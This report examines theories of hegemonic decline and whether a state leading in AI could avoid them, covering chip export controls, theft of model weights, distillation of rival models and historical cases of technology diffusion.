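# Mechanisms of hegemonic decline and whether AI could neutralize them

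## The theories of hegemonic decline and what an escape would require

In hegemonic decline, the leading state in an international system loses its lead over the others. This state, the hegemon, has enough power to set and enforce most of the system's rules, from the division of territory to the terms of trade. Britain held the position for about a century after the Napoleonic Wars, and the United States took it over after the Second World War. Relative decline is a fall in a state's power compared with others, and it can happen while the state's wealth grows. Britain grew richer in the decades before 1914 while Germany, the United States and Japan were rising to challenge it.

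A state that led in artificial intelligence (AI) might grow faster than its rivals, withhold from them the technology on which its lead rests, or defend itself with machines instead of expensive soldiers. Whether any of this would keep the state dominant depends on why leading states decline. Three books from the 1980s offer overlapping but different explanations.

### Three explanations

Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, set out to explain how international systems change and why they have so often changed through war. In his account, a system is stable as long as no state expects to gain from changing it. But states grow at different rates, so power shifts away from the old leader while the rules still favour it. Rising states eventually expect to gain more than they would lose by challenging the system. In Danspeckgruber's *Robert Gilpin and International Relations*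 (2012), Benjamin Cohen, who taught alongside Gilpin, traces his interest in the subject to the upheavals he watched from the 1960s on: the revival of Europe and Japan, the breakdown of the Bretton Woods monetary system, and the energy crisis. The economist Charles Kindleberger had argued in 1973 that the world economy needs one dominant country to stabilise it. Gilpin adopted this idea but expected the dominant country to act in its own interest and to use coercion when that was to its advantage.

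In *The rise and decline of nations*, Olson (1982) asked why the relative economic fortunes of countries and regions had shifted so much since the war, rather than why hegemons as such decline. He put the shifts down to lobbies. As Econlib, an online economics library, summarises his argument, many organised groups win restrictions on competition that gain them less than everybody else loses, and enough such groups together can slow a whole economy. Olson called these groups "distributional coalitions", and he called the slowing that follows as they accumulate in a stable society "institutional sclerosis". Rosser, in *The rise and decline of Mancur Olson's view*, treats the book as the grand application to world history of a theory of group behaviour that Olson had published in 1965.

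The best seller among the three was a work of history, Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux* (Kennedy, 2023) restates the thesis that military strength depends on productive strength relative to other states, and that because economies grow unevenly, no country can expect to stay first forever. Kennedy uses the term "imperial overstretch" for a state having more commitments than it can defend. A February 1988 review in The New York Review of Books quotes his original claim that every major shift in the military balance had followed a shift in the productive balance, and that the side with more material resources had always won the major great-power wars. The reviewer admired the book but thought it overlooked factors that can't be quantified, such as nationalism and religious faith.

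Kennedy's experience shows how hard it is to predict the timing of decline. When his book appeared in January 1988, readers took it as a diagnosis of the United States, at a time when the Soviet Union seemed secure and Japan unstoppable. Within four years the Soviet Union had dissolved, Japan's long expansion had stalled, and American power had risen in relative terms. Kennedy concedes that the book might have missed its moment if it had come out in 1991. He still holds that the underlying shifts continue, and he points to China, whose total output may by now exceed America's. His position is defensible, but a theory that gets the direction right without specifying the timing is hard to disprove. Without a predicted timing, it is also hard to tell whether a new technology has ended a decline or only interrupted it.

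### How the costs overtake the means

Gilpin's account is the broadest of the three, and the other two fit within it fairly well. It begins with a rising state, which profits from expansion at first because the revenue from new territory, trade or influence grows faster than the cost of getting it. Returns later diminish as supply lines lengthen and opponents resist more strongly, and the state stops expanding when further expansion would cost as much as it would bring in.

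Gilpin's central proposition is that the state cannot stay at this point, because the cost of upholding the status quo then tends to rise faster than the economic capacity to pay for it. These are protection costs: armed forces, subsidies to allies, foreign aid, and the upkeep of an international economic order. He regards them as a drain because they do not add to what the economy can produce. The state has to pay them from its economic surplus, the output left after necessary consumption.

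If protection costs rise even slightly faster than national income, their share of income can become large over several decades. Suppose a hegemon spends 5 percent of its national income on protection, that income grows by 3 percent a year, and that protection costs grow by 5 percent. The share rises only slightly each year, but it doubles to 10 percent in about 36 years and doubles again in the next 36. These figures are invented, and how fast the share doubles depends only on the gap between the two growth rates.

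What the extra spending displaces follows from an accounting identity. Gilpin divides national income into three uses:

Y = P + C + I

Here Y is national income, P is protection, C is household and non-military government consumption, and I is productive investment. Protection also includes the cost of securing citizens' property at home. Because the three shares must add up to one, investment's share falls when the shares of protection and consumption rise, unless the state can draw resources from other economies through tribute, borrowing or favourable terms of trade. If protection goes from 5 to 10 percent of income and consumption from 75 to 78, investment drops from 20 to 12. Lower investment slows the growth of Y, which makes the next year's income even harder to divide. Gilpin describes this as a downward spiral and expects politics to become more bitter as it proceeds, because groups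 that could all gain while income was growing begin to fight over their shares.

An identity is true by definition, so it explains nothing by itself. The explanation comes from Gilpin's reasons why P and C should rise and growth in Y should slow. Five arise inside the leading state and two outside it.

| Cause | Origin | What happens | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing growth | Internal | Each wave of innovation runs its course and returns diminish | Y grows more slowly |
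| Dearer military power | Internal | The most efficient weapons cost more, and so do recruits in a rich society | P rises |
| Rising consumption | Internal | Private and public consumption grow faster than output | C rises |
| Shift to services | Internal | Labour moves into services, where productivity tends to grow more slowly than in manufacturing | Y grows more slowly |
| Corrupting affluence | Internal | People take their position for granted, and private interests part from public ones | Y slows, and so does willingness to pay for P |
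| Costlier dominance | External | Rivals multiply and strengthen, while allies leave the leader to pay | P rises |
| Lost technological leadership | External | The leader's techniques spread, and new centres of innovation appear elsewhere | Rivals grow faster, and P rises in response |

Gilpin warns that the division between internal and external causes is a convenience, since many of the same forces appear on both sides. Military costs, for example, rise partly because weapons become more elaborate and partly because rivals have acquired the old ones. Some causes are also easier to measure than others. Output, taxes and military budgets can be counted, at least in modern states, but the corruption of a people by wealth is harder to establish. Moralists in every age have lamented it, and Gilpin advises scholars not to take these laments at face value, though he thinks their recurrence means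 something.

Kennedy's overstretch corresponds to the widening gap between P and what the economy can bear. Olson's coalitions help explain why vested interests and rigid institutions block the reforms that would restore growth, a point Gilpin had mentioned a year earlier but not developed. Gilpin's claim that a leader overpays for a common defence, because its allies know it will defend the status quo anyway, comes from a 1966 article by Olson and Richard Zeckhauser.

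Gilpin speaks of laws, such as a law of uneven growth, but a footnote early in his book defines a law as a general tendency that other developments may counteract. He also presents his ideas as generalisations from history and says he has not tested them. In *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics*, Ikenberry introduces nine later scholars who took Gilpin's book as their starting point. Most reject a rigid cycle of rise and decline, arguing that states, economies, technologies and the means of violence change permanently over the centuries, so the future never simply reproduces the past. One can therefore argue that a hegemon could escape decline without refuting Gilpin, by identifying a counteracting development and showing that it is strong enough.

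### Ways out, and two states that lasted

Gilpin himself discusses how a leading state can restore the balance. It can find more resources, or it can reduce its costs.

The usual ways of raising resources work poorly. Higher taxes and tribute provoke resistance. Athens's allies revolted when it demanded more, and the French monarchy's attempt to raise taxes to meet the British challenge helped set off the Revolution. Inflation and manipulated terms of trade hide the burden for a while, but eventually meet resistance too. Gilpin instead recommends innovation, in organisation as much as in technology, which lets a state do more with what it has or increases its total resources. But an ageing society finds innovation hard. People defend privileges and proven methods, the failure to innovate deepens the decline, and the resulting gloom discourages further attempts. Gilpin thinks a state can escape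 this cycle, and he credits Britain with several renewals over three centuries before its long decline began.

A state can reduce its costs in several ways. It may attack a rising rival before the rival grows too strong, or expand to a frontier that is cheaper to defend, as Rome did in its later expansion. It may also retrench by giving up exposed positions, sharing burdens with allies or making concessions. But retrenchment signals weakness, which leads allies to seek better terms elsewhere and rivals to press their advantage. According to Gilpin, this is why states seldom choose it freely.

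His model of successful retrenchment is Britain before 1914. It accepted American primacy in the Caribbean in the 1890s, allied with Japan in 1902, and settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. These steps freed its strength to face Germany. Kennedy reads the same period in almost the opposite way, and names Edwardian Britain, along with imperial Spain, as a power that found it nearly impossible to rank its assets and obligations. The two judgments are partly compatible, because Britain reduced the number of its rivals but kept its empire. Gilpin notes the view that it should have left India and become fully a European power. So even the best example of retrenchment is disputed, and it ended in a world war.

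Two older states come closer to a real escape. One is Venice, a city-state run by a small aristocracy. For centuries, this aristocracy managed the shares of P, C and I with unusual discipline, holding down consumption and moving resources between protection and investment as circumstances required. Venice also deliberately alternated between advance and retreat. By Gilpin's count, it kept its position in Mediterranean trade for about a thousand years.

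Imperial China relied more on growth. Gilpin takes the case from the historian Mark Elvin, who thought that an empire's costs tend to increase geometrically with its size while its resources increase only arithmetically, so a large state must outperform its neighbours to survive. China did so for very long periods. Its economy innovated unusually fast for the time, and production rose faster than the cost of defence, whereas Rome's economy stagnated and Rome eventually could not pay for its defence. China also had an open frontier in the south. By settling it and extending its administration there, China kept the gains that usually go to a less developed neighbour.

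How each run ended matters as much as how long it lasted. Venice lost its place when the Turks closed the eastern trade routes and an innovative Atlantic economy grew up out of its reach. No reallocation of the Venetian budget could have prevented either. China's technical lead did not protect it from the Mongols, who had acquired Chinese metallurgy, and its growth eventually gave out in what Elvin called a high-level equilibrium trap, in which returns diminished and technology stood still. Each state dealt well with some of the causes in the table but succumbed to others. Gilpin also picked these cases because they lasted, and he offers no count of states that tried the same policies and fell early. The cases therefore show that decline can take a very long time, but not that good management was the reason.

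### What AI would have to change

Gilpin, writing at a time of worry about slowing innovation, thought that whichever economy broke through the apparent stagnation would undoubtedly become the global power of the future. If AI provides that breakthrough, his prediction favors the country that leads in it. But he also held that states can at best slow the spread of the technology behind their power. Together, these views imply that the cycle would repeat, with a new or renewed leader losing its advantage as the technology spreads. The case for an escape therefore depends on AI differing from earlier technologies in some way that matters to the causes of decline.

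A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and the necessary hardware can run the model. That hardware is called compute, meaning processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, which developers use both to train models and to run them. Much of the argument about whether an AI lead would last depends on the fact that weights are as easy to copy as any other file, while chips and power stations are not.

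In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all the economically valuable work that people can do. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and each gain in capability helps produce further gains. In late 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. They still fail at much of the work that people do for pay, so AGI by this definition does not yet exist.

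Claims that AI could end hegemonic decline tend to conflate quite different effects. The earlier example, in which income grows at 3 percent and protection costs grow at 5 percent, can show how these effects differ.

AI may delay a mechanism of decline without stopping it. If income grows 3 percent a year and automation cuts the growth of protection costs from 5 percent a year to 4, their share of income would double in about 72 years instead of 36. That delay would be valuable, but the share would still rise.

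AI may reverse a mechanism temporarily. Suppose the share has reached 10 percent when AI raises national income once, by half, and the old growth rates then resume. The share immediately falls below 7 percent, but returns to 10 percent after about 21 years. For most of that period, an observer would see a healthier hegemon than before and might well conclude that the theory had failed.

AI may instead remove the cause. In the example, protection costs would have to stop growing faster than income and never start again, through permanently faster growth, permanently cheaper defence, or some of each. A large gain is not enough if costs still grow faster than income afterwards.

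All three calculations assume that rivals' capabilities stay the same, but AI may benefit rivals as well as the leader. Protection costs depend on what those rivals can do. If their incomes also rise by half and they spend the same fraction on arms as before, the leader may have to raise its own military spending by half to keep its margin, which would immediately bring the share back to 10 percent. Shared gains can still ease the domestic quarrel over consumption and investment, because there is more to divide. But a technology that enriches all states equally does not change their relative positions. If followers can adopt it more cheaply than the leader could develop it, the leader may lose ground even as every state grows richer.

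## How a leading state's techniques spread to its challengers

Gilpin's account of decline relies heavily on followers being able to adopt a technique more cheaply than the leader developed it. He argues that a state rises because it does something better than its neighbours. Before the modern era this was usually fighting or governing, and since then it has more often been producing goods. Dominance is cheap while the advantage lasts, but diffusion of technique, the spread of a leader's methods to other states, raises the leader's protection costs. If one of the leader's warships is worth two of a rival's, for example, the leader can match a hundred rival ships with fifty. If the rival replaces its ships with equally good ones, the leader needs a hundred, and its naval costs double although the rival's fleet has not grown.

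### How techniques travel, and who gains most

The leader does much of the spreading itself. German tribes learned Roman military skills, and modern empires taught their subjects how to run armies, governments and industries. Gilpin notes that Marx saw imperialism as a major force for diffusion. In a modern economy, trade, foreign investment and technology sales also carry techniques abroad. A world market first concentrates wealth in the most efficient economy, but over time it spreads growth to new centres, which often overtake the old one. Gilpin thinks American dominance eroded sooner than British dominance partly because American techniques reached competitors faster. He quotes the economic historian Carlo Cipolla, who wrote that neighbours that have profited from an empire's trade and technology become a threat to it, so the empire has to spend more on defence.

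According to Gilpin, states at the edge of the system should gain most from the spread of techniques. Macedonia and Rome in the ancient world, Britain in early modern Europe and the United States in the nineteenth century were close enough to the centre to learn from it, but far enough away that distance weakened any force sent against them. Their institutions were less settled, which made them more open to new ideas, and they wasted less on constant wars. The United States also had a vast frontier of unused resources to which it could apply what it learned.

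Gilpin draws on the historian Arnold Toynbee, who argued in 1931 that states at the centre of a civilisation keep one another small by fighting, while larger states form around them. Toynbee saw this happening in Europe, where the number of sovereign states had risen from 21 in 1910 to 30 in 1930. He expected the Soviet Union, Brazil, Canada, China and India to join the United States as giants. The Soviet Union and China did become great powers, and India may be on its way. Brazil and Canada did not, though both had size, resources and a safe distance from Europe's wars. Germany overtook Britain in several industries despite being in the middle of Europe, with strong rivals on both sides. A position at the edge probably helps a state rise, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

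Gilpin allows for such exceptions by making diffusion depend on the follower's capacity and willingness to learn. Medieval Muslim empires made little use of artillery. Rulers in late imperial China and premodern Japan kept advanced weapons out because they feared arming the lower classes. Gilpin admits that he cannot explain why societies differ so much in this respect, so his theory cannot predict which followers will become challengers.

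A leading state may also lose its advantage when no one copies its techniques, because important innovations tend to cluster in one place for a while and then appear somewhere else. Britain led in steam power, iron and textiles, Germany later led in chemicals and electrical goods, and the United States led in cars, electronics and petrochemicals. Even a perfectly enforced ban on exporting British steam engines would not have stopped Germany from taking the lead in chemicals.

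### The advantages of backwardness

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron used the term "advantages of backwardness" for what a follower gains by adopting proven methods without paying to invent them or to scrap old ones. The follower avoids the experiments that failed and can start with the latest version of what worked. Thorstein Veblen had made a similar argument in his 1915 book on imperial Germany. He thought imitators could use a borrowed technology more efficiently than its inventors because they had lower living standards and less wasteful habits. The pioneer was also stuck with its old equipment. Britain's railway wagons were too small by then, but the country had built its sidings and loading yards to fit them, so nobody could sensibly replace the wagons alone.

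Raymond Vernon's product cycle describes the same movement for a single product. A firm in a rich country first makes a new product close to its engineers and early customers, because the design is still changing. Once the design settles, cost matters more, and production moves to countries where it is cheaper. The country that invented the product may eventually import it.

Whether copying pays better than inventing depends on the delay as well as the saving. Suppose a technique costs 100 to invent and 40 to copy, and earns 20 a year for each country that uses it. The follower saves 60, which equals three years of earnings. If it copies the technique in less than three years, it comes out ahead of the inventor. If it takes five, it stays 40 behind. More generally, the follower does better than the inventor when

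(1 − c) × I > b × L

Here, I is the cost of invention, c is the cost of copying as a share of I, b is the yearly benefit, and L is the delay in years. The figures are hypothetical, and the formula leaves out interest and any extra profit the inventor makes while it has no competitor.

A follower that copies a technique slowly still acquires it eventually. The leader then keeps what it has already gained but loses its superiority until it invents something else. If the leader produces a new generation of technology every ten years and the follower copies each one in five, the leader has the better technology half the time. If copying takes twelve years, the leader is always at least one generation ahead. Slowing diffusion can therefore preserve a technical lead indefinitely, as long as the leader keeps innovating at the same pace and the follower does not learn to copy faster.

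### Attempts to keep a technique at home

Gilpin names Greek fire, nuclear energy, the spinning jenny and the electronic computer as examples of techniques that states failed to contain in the long run. He gives no dates, but in these cases "the long run" ranged from a few years to several centuries.

Greek fire was an incendiary liquid that Byzantine ships used against enemy fleets from the 670s. The emperors guarded both the recipe and the equipment. In the early ninth century the Bulgars captured some of the liquid and three dozen of the tubes that projected it, but apparently never managed to use them. Muslim fleets had liquid fire by around that time, which suggests a lag of perhaps 150 to 200 years, though nobody knows how closely it resembled the original. The Byzantines themselves seem to have eventually lost the recipe. Because the secret lasted longer than Britain's period of leadership,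 Greek fire is a weak example of a failed attempt to stop diffusion. But it did not prevent the empire from losing most of its territory to enemies who lacked it.

In the eighteenth century Britain banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of workers who knew how to build them, but neither ban kept the techniques from spreading. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island, about twenty years after Richard Arkwright had patented them in England. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

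Nuclear weapons spread quickly to a few states and slowly to others. The United States exploded the first one in July 1945, and in 1946 Congress cut off the exchange of nuclear information even with Britain, a partner in the wartime project. The Soviet Union, helped by its spies, tested a close copy of an American bomb in August 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, so these four powers lagged the United States by four to 19 years. India's first test came 29 years after the American one, Pakistan's 53 years after and North Korea's 61.

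Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although many more could build them. Most of the others lack enriched uranium or plutonium, rely on an ally's protection, or have renounced the weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. Efforts to stop their spread have therefore worked fairly well against most countries for about eighty years, but they failed within four years against the Soviet Union, the rival whose success mattered most to the American position.

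### Why complex weapons are harder to copy

Gilpin thought that technology was harder than ever to contain because it now rested on easily accessible scientific knowledge. But Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become harder to copy because they are more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of possible conflicts between components grows much faster than the number of components. Five hundred components can form about 125,000 pairs, while 300,000 can form about 45 billion, though most of these pairs never interact. Software adds to the difficulty, having grown from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015.

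To copy such a machine, a state needs absorptive capacity, meaning laboratories, test sites, precise machine tools and people who have built similar things before. In the early twentieth century a country could take much of this from civilian industry, but few civilian factories now work to the necessary precision. Three screws sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft easier for radar to detect. Stolen information is often useless without the right equipment. Soviet spies found out how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines could not cut metal accurately enough to make them.

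The copier also lacks tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and can't fully write down. Even an inventor can lose it. When the United States needed more of a material code-named Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, it found few records of how it had made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. Slater could carry the essentials of a cotton mill in his head, but more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so one defector could take only a fraction of what they knew.

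Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two rising powers, one of which is Germany before the First World War. In 1906 Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought*, which made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, although it had little experience building warships and the admiral in charge had opposed costlier designs. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets were about equally accurate, with 2.45 percent of British shots and 2.3 percent of German shots hitting their targets.

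China's J-20 stealth fighter took much longer. China began work on it in the late 1990s and later stole about fifty terabytes of American data, including fighter designs. It also obtained the wreck of an American stealth aircraft and had broad access to foreign engines and expertise. The J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, the American fighter it was meant to rival. Both took about twenty years to develop. Gilli and Gilli still judged the J-20 worse than the F-22 in stealth and engines, and probably in electronics, a weakness they inferred from reported trouble with the flight software.

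They put China's saving at 14 to 20 percent per aircraft. The prices they give, $100–120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent. That is still modest, but a copier saves mainly on research and failed designs, which unit prices may not include.

The comparison between Germany and China has another weakness. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial economies, with excellent steel and chemical industries. China in the late 1990s was much poorer and had mostly built fighters to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the difference between three years and twenty may therefore come from the followers rather than the weapons. Japan is a better comparison, which Gilli and Gilli mention only briefly. In 1905 its navy relied mostly on British-built warships, yet by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster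 and larger than their British counterparts. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan was a leader in high technology and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C on which it was based, and cost at least twice as much. Japan had become a far stronger follower but did worse at copying, as one would expect if the weapons had become harder to copy.

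Events since 2019 support part of the argument. The J-20A, an improved version of the J-20, flew in rehearsals for the Zhuhai airshow on December 4, 2026. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick 2026) reports that the two aircraft identified so far still had engines from the older WS-10 series. A prototype reportedly flew in 2023 with the more powerful WS-15, which should allow sustained supersonic flight without afterburners, but it is unclear how many aircraft in service have it. Nearly thirty years after the project began, China has replaced Russian engines with its own, but they may not match the F-22's.

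The size of China's J-20 fleet is harder to reconcile with a secure American lead. The Week's *Beijing has 500 fifth-gen fighter jets, IAF has none* (2026) cites estimates of up to 500 J-20s in service. That is more than twice the number of F-22s ever built, though the United States also flies the newer F-35. Frank Kendall, the US Air Force Secretary until January 2025, told Altman in *How China's Stealth Technology Stacks Up* (2026) that American stealth technology was still more sophisticated. He also said that China was improving and that its aircraft, long-range missiles and electronic warfare made a capable package.

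Kendall's view and Gilli and Gilli's findings are compatible, and together they limit how far the J-20 case counts against Gilpin. A challenger can make dominance more expensive without matching the leader's best aircraft, provided it has enough good aircraft and weapons that exploit the leader's weak points. China, for example, has developed very long-range air-to-air missiles that can threaten the tankers American fighters depend on. Gilli and Gilli show that copying the most advanced weapons is slow and saves less than theorists assumed, but not that the leader's costs stop rising in the meantime.

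### Money, organisation and the time adoption takes

A state that can copy a technique may still be unable to use it well. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that adopting a military innovation takes both money and the organisational capacity to change how a force recruits, trains and fights. A state without the money may look for a substitute such as an alliance. If adoption requires deep reorganisation, fewer states will manage it, however rich they are. Horowitz studies battlefleets, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide terrorism. Carriers require a lot of money and organisation, and few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs little, so wealth cannot explain why only some armed groups adopted it.

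Organisational capacity is hard to measure. Horowitz uses age to measure it in terrorist groups, following Olson's idea that older organisations are more rigid. In an exchange on the online forum H-Diplo/ISSF, Andrea and Mauro Gilli object that age does not fit the management research behind the theory and that size would be a better measure. The choice also matters for states, because if age makes organisations rigid, a long-established hegemon may be slow to adopt even its own inventions, and a young challenger may use them better. A large challenger would not have this advantage if rigidity came from size instead.

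*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, measures how long countries took to adopt 15 civilian technologies, including railways, telephones and personal computers. It covers 166 countries over about two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lags varied greatly and were shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

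Shorter lags need not contradict Gilli and Gilli, because Comin and Hobijn count a country as an adopter once people there use a technology, even if they import all of it. A country can start using mobile phones within a few years and remain unable to make their chips for decades. Use may well be spreading faster while the ability to make the most advanced products spreads more slowly. The faster spread of use is the greater threat to a hegemon's economic lead, since most of the gain in productivity comes from use. The slower spread of production may matter more for its military lead, because a challenger that relies on imported weapons can lose its supply in a crisis.

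### What makes a technique slow to spread

Techniques spread at different rates. A follower's capacity to absorb them always matters, but some techniques require much more capacity than others.

A large fixed cost keeps out small and poor states but does much less to stop a rival of the leader's own size, the kind of state that can challenge a hegemon. China spent about $22 billion on aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015 and still had trouble with them, so money was evidently not the main obstacle.

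Scarce inputs can keep even a rich challenger from copying the leader's techniques, as uranium and plutonium have done for nuclear weapons. The barrier is strongest when the leader or its allies control the supply and there is no substitute. It also gives the challenger a reason to build its own supply, and once it has one, the leader cannot restore the barrier.

Secrecy protects a technique best when outsiders cannot infer it from its effects, as with Greek fire. It fails when one person can carry the technique abroad, when spies can copy it, or when rivals discover it independently. In AI, export controls on chips rely on the chips being scarce, while protecting model weights from theft relies on secrecy.

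Tacit knowledge is probably the most durable barrier to imitation in the military cases, because a rival cannot steal experience. But the leader has to keep practising to retain it. Only six years after the United States stopped building the F-22, an Air Force study put the cost of restarting production at $10 billion. Gilli and Gilli thought artificial intelligence could complement human creativity and intuition but not replace them. They wrote before AI models could do much engineering work, however. A model that supplied some of the experience a follower lacks would lower this barrier too.

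## Whether a state can keep AI capabilities from its rivals

Frontier AI has several features that make a technique slow to spread. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of scarce chips, data centres that cost billions of dollars, and engineers with rare experience. The developer can also sell the benefits without handing over the technique, because customers send questions and receive answers over the internet while the model weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer can monitor what customers ask and cut any of them off the same day.

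No one can memorise a model's weights the way Samuel Slater memorised the workings of a cotton mill. On this view, a leading state could earn money from AI abroad and make other countries depend on it, while keeping the means of producing it at home.

The secrets may also become easier to keep as AI improves. One participant in the discussion of Tom Davidson's 2025 essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AIs replaced human researchers. The participant reasoned that a foreign service could not recruit a spy in a laboratory without human staff, and that a developer could stop its AIs from leaking more easily than it could silence a whole industry. Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but doubted that it accounted for much of the spread of capabilities. He thought rivals learned more from the products companies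 sold and the results they published.

### Chips and rented computing

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips, and many of the machines that make them, to China. These controls are partly effective because few firms can supply this technology. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML alone sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship one of those machines to China.

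Licensing blocks large, open purchases, but it does less against smuggling through third countries. *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, describes a campaign that combines legal and illegal purchases. PBS News reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on December 3, 2026, that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the 2024 total at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

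A Chinese lab could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on them in another country's data centres. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to prevent this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, one of China's leading labs, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The rule is only weeks old and will be hard to enforce against customers who hide their ownership or spread their demand over many suppliers.

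The leading state has more control over chips its rivals rent than over chips they smuggle, because the provider can cut off a renter's access, while a smuggled chip works for years. But neither kind of chip control stops labs from doing more with the chips they have. According to Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), American labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese firms work more efficiently and may give up some performance.

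### Stolen weights

A rival that stole a model's weights would avoid the whole cost of training it. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, take up about a terabyte, a small fraction of the American data that China reportedly stole while developing the J-20. Companies can encrypt the weights, limit who can reach them, and restrict how much data leaves the building, but a rival needs only one successful theft to get the model.

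In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that American labs were so insecure that China could easily steal their model weights and research secrets. He attributed at least half of the progress in AI to better algorithms. If the United States kept those algorithms secret, he wrote, they might soon give it an advantage equivalent to having ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

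The evidence since then is thin. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that it had exposed no model weights and that Cathedral had overstated the risk. The incident doesn't show whether the weights would be safe from a major intelligence service, and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to hide the theft.

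Stolen weights also lose value quickly while developers keep building better models. The thief gets only one generation of models, needs chips to run it, and still has to learn how to build the next. Theft would give a more lasting advantage if the stolen model could do AI research well enough to help build its successor, which was Aschenbrenner's main fear.

### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When competitors do it against the owner's wishes, selling access by the query starts to spread the model's capabilities to them.

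Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could produce, so capping each account's usage would have done little to stop them. By September the company was accusing seven labs. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba.

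NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The companies get around regional bans and account blocks by using intermediaries and several access routes at once. The agencies say distillation makes development faster and cheaper. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could undercut the chip controls, because labs can build capabilities by drawing on those of their American competitors.

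How much of China's progress comes from distillation is unknown. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' figures nor Anthropic's measure it. The accusers also have an interest in the answer, since American companies would like their rivals' success to look copied. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, provides one piece of evidence in the accusers' favour. Its founder reportedly barred his researchers from distilling rival models in 2023, and Stan (2026) writes in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the founder accepted slower progress as a result.

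Labs have begun to defend themselves against distillation. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic has stopped users from altering the history of a conversation, which limits how much of the model's reasoning they can extract. As of October 2026, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its export blacklist, for distillation.

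Distillation can bring a lab's model closer to the one it copies, but it offers no obvious way to surpass it. The lab also needs new answers from each generation of the leader's model, so a lab that relied on distillation alone would stay behind the leader. It would fall further behind if the leader stopped selling access to customers it could not identify, though the leader would then lose some of the revenue that pays for its next model.

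### Publications, open models and people

American labs once published much of what they learned. In 2017 researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a paper that anyone could read. The leading labs are now far more secretive, but competitors can still learn what is possible from a new product. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but did not explain in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a paper on the method. The security agencies say that DeepSeek used the outputs of American models to train R1, so DeepSeek may have relied on more than the knowledge that such a model was possible.

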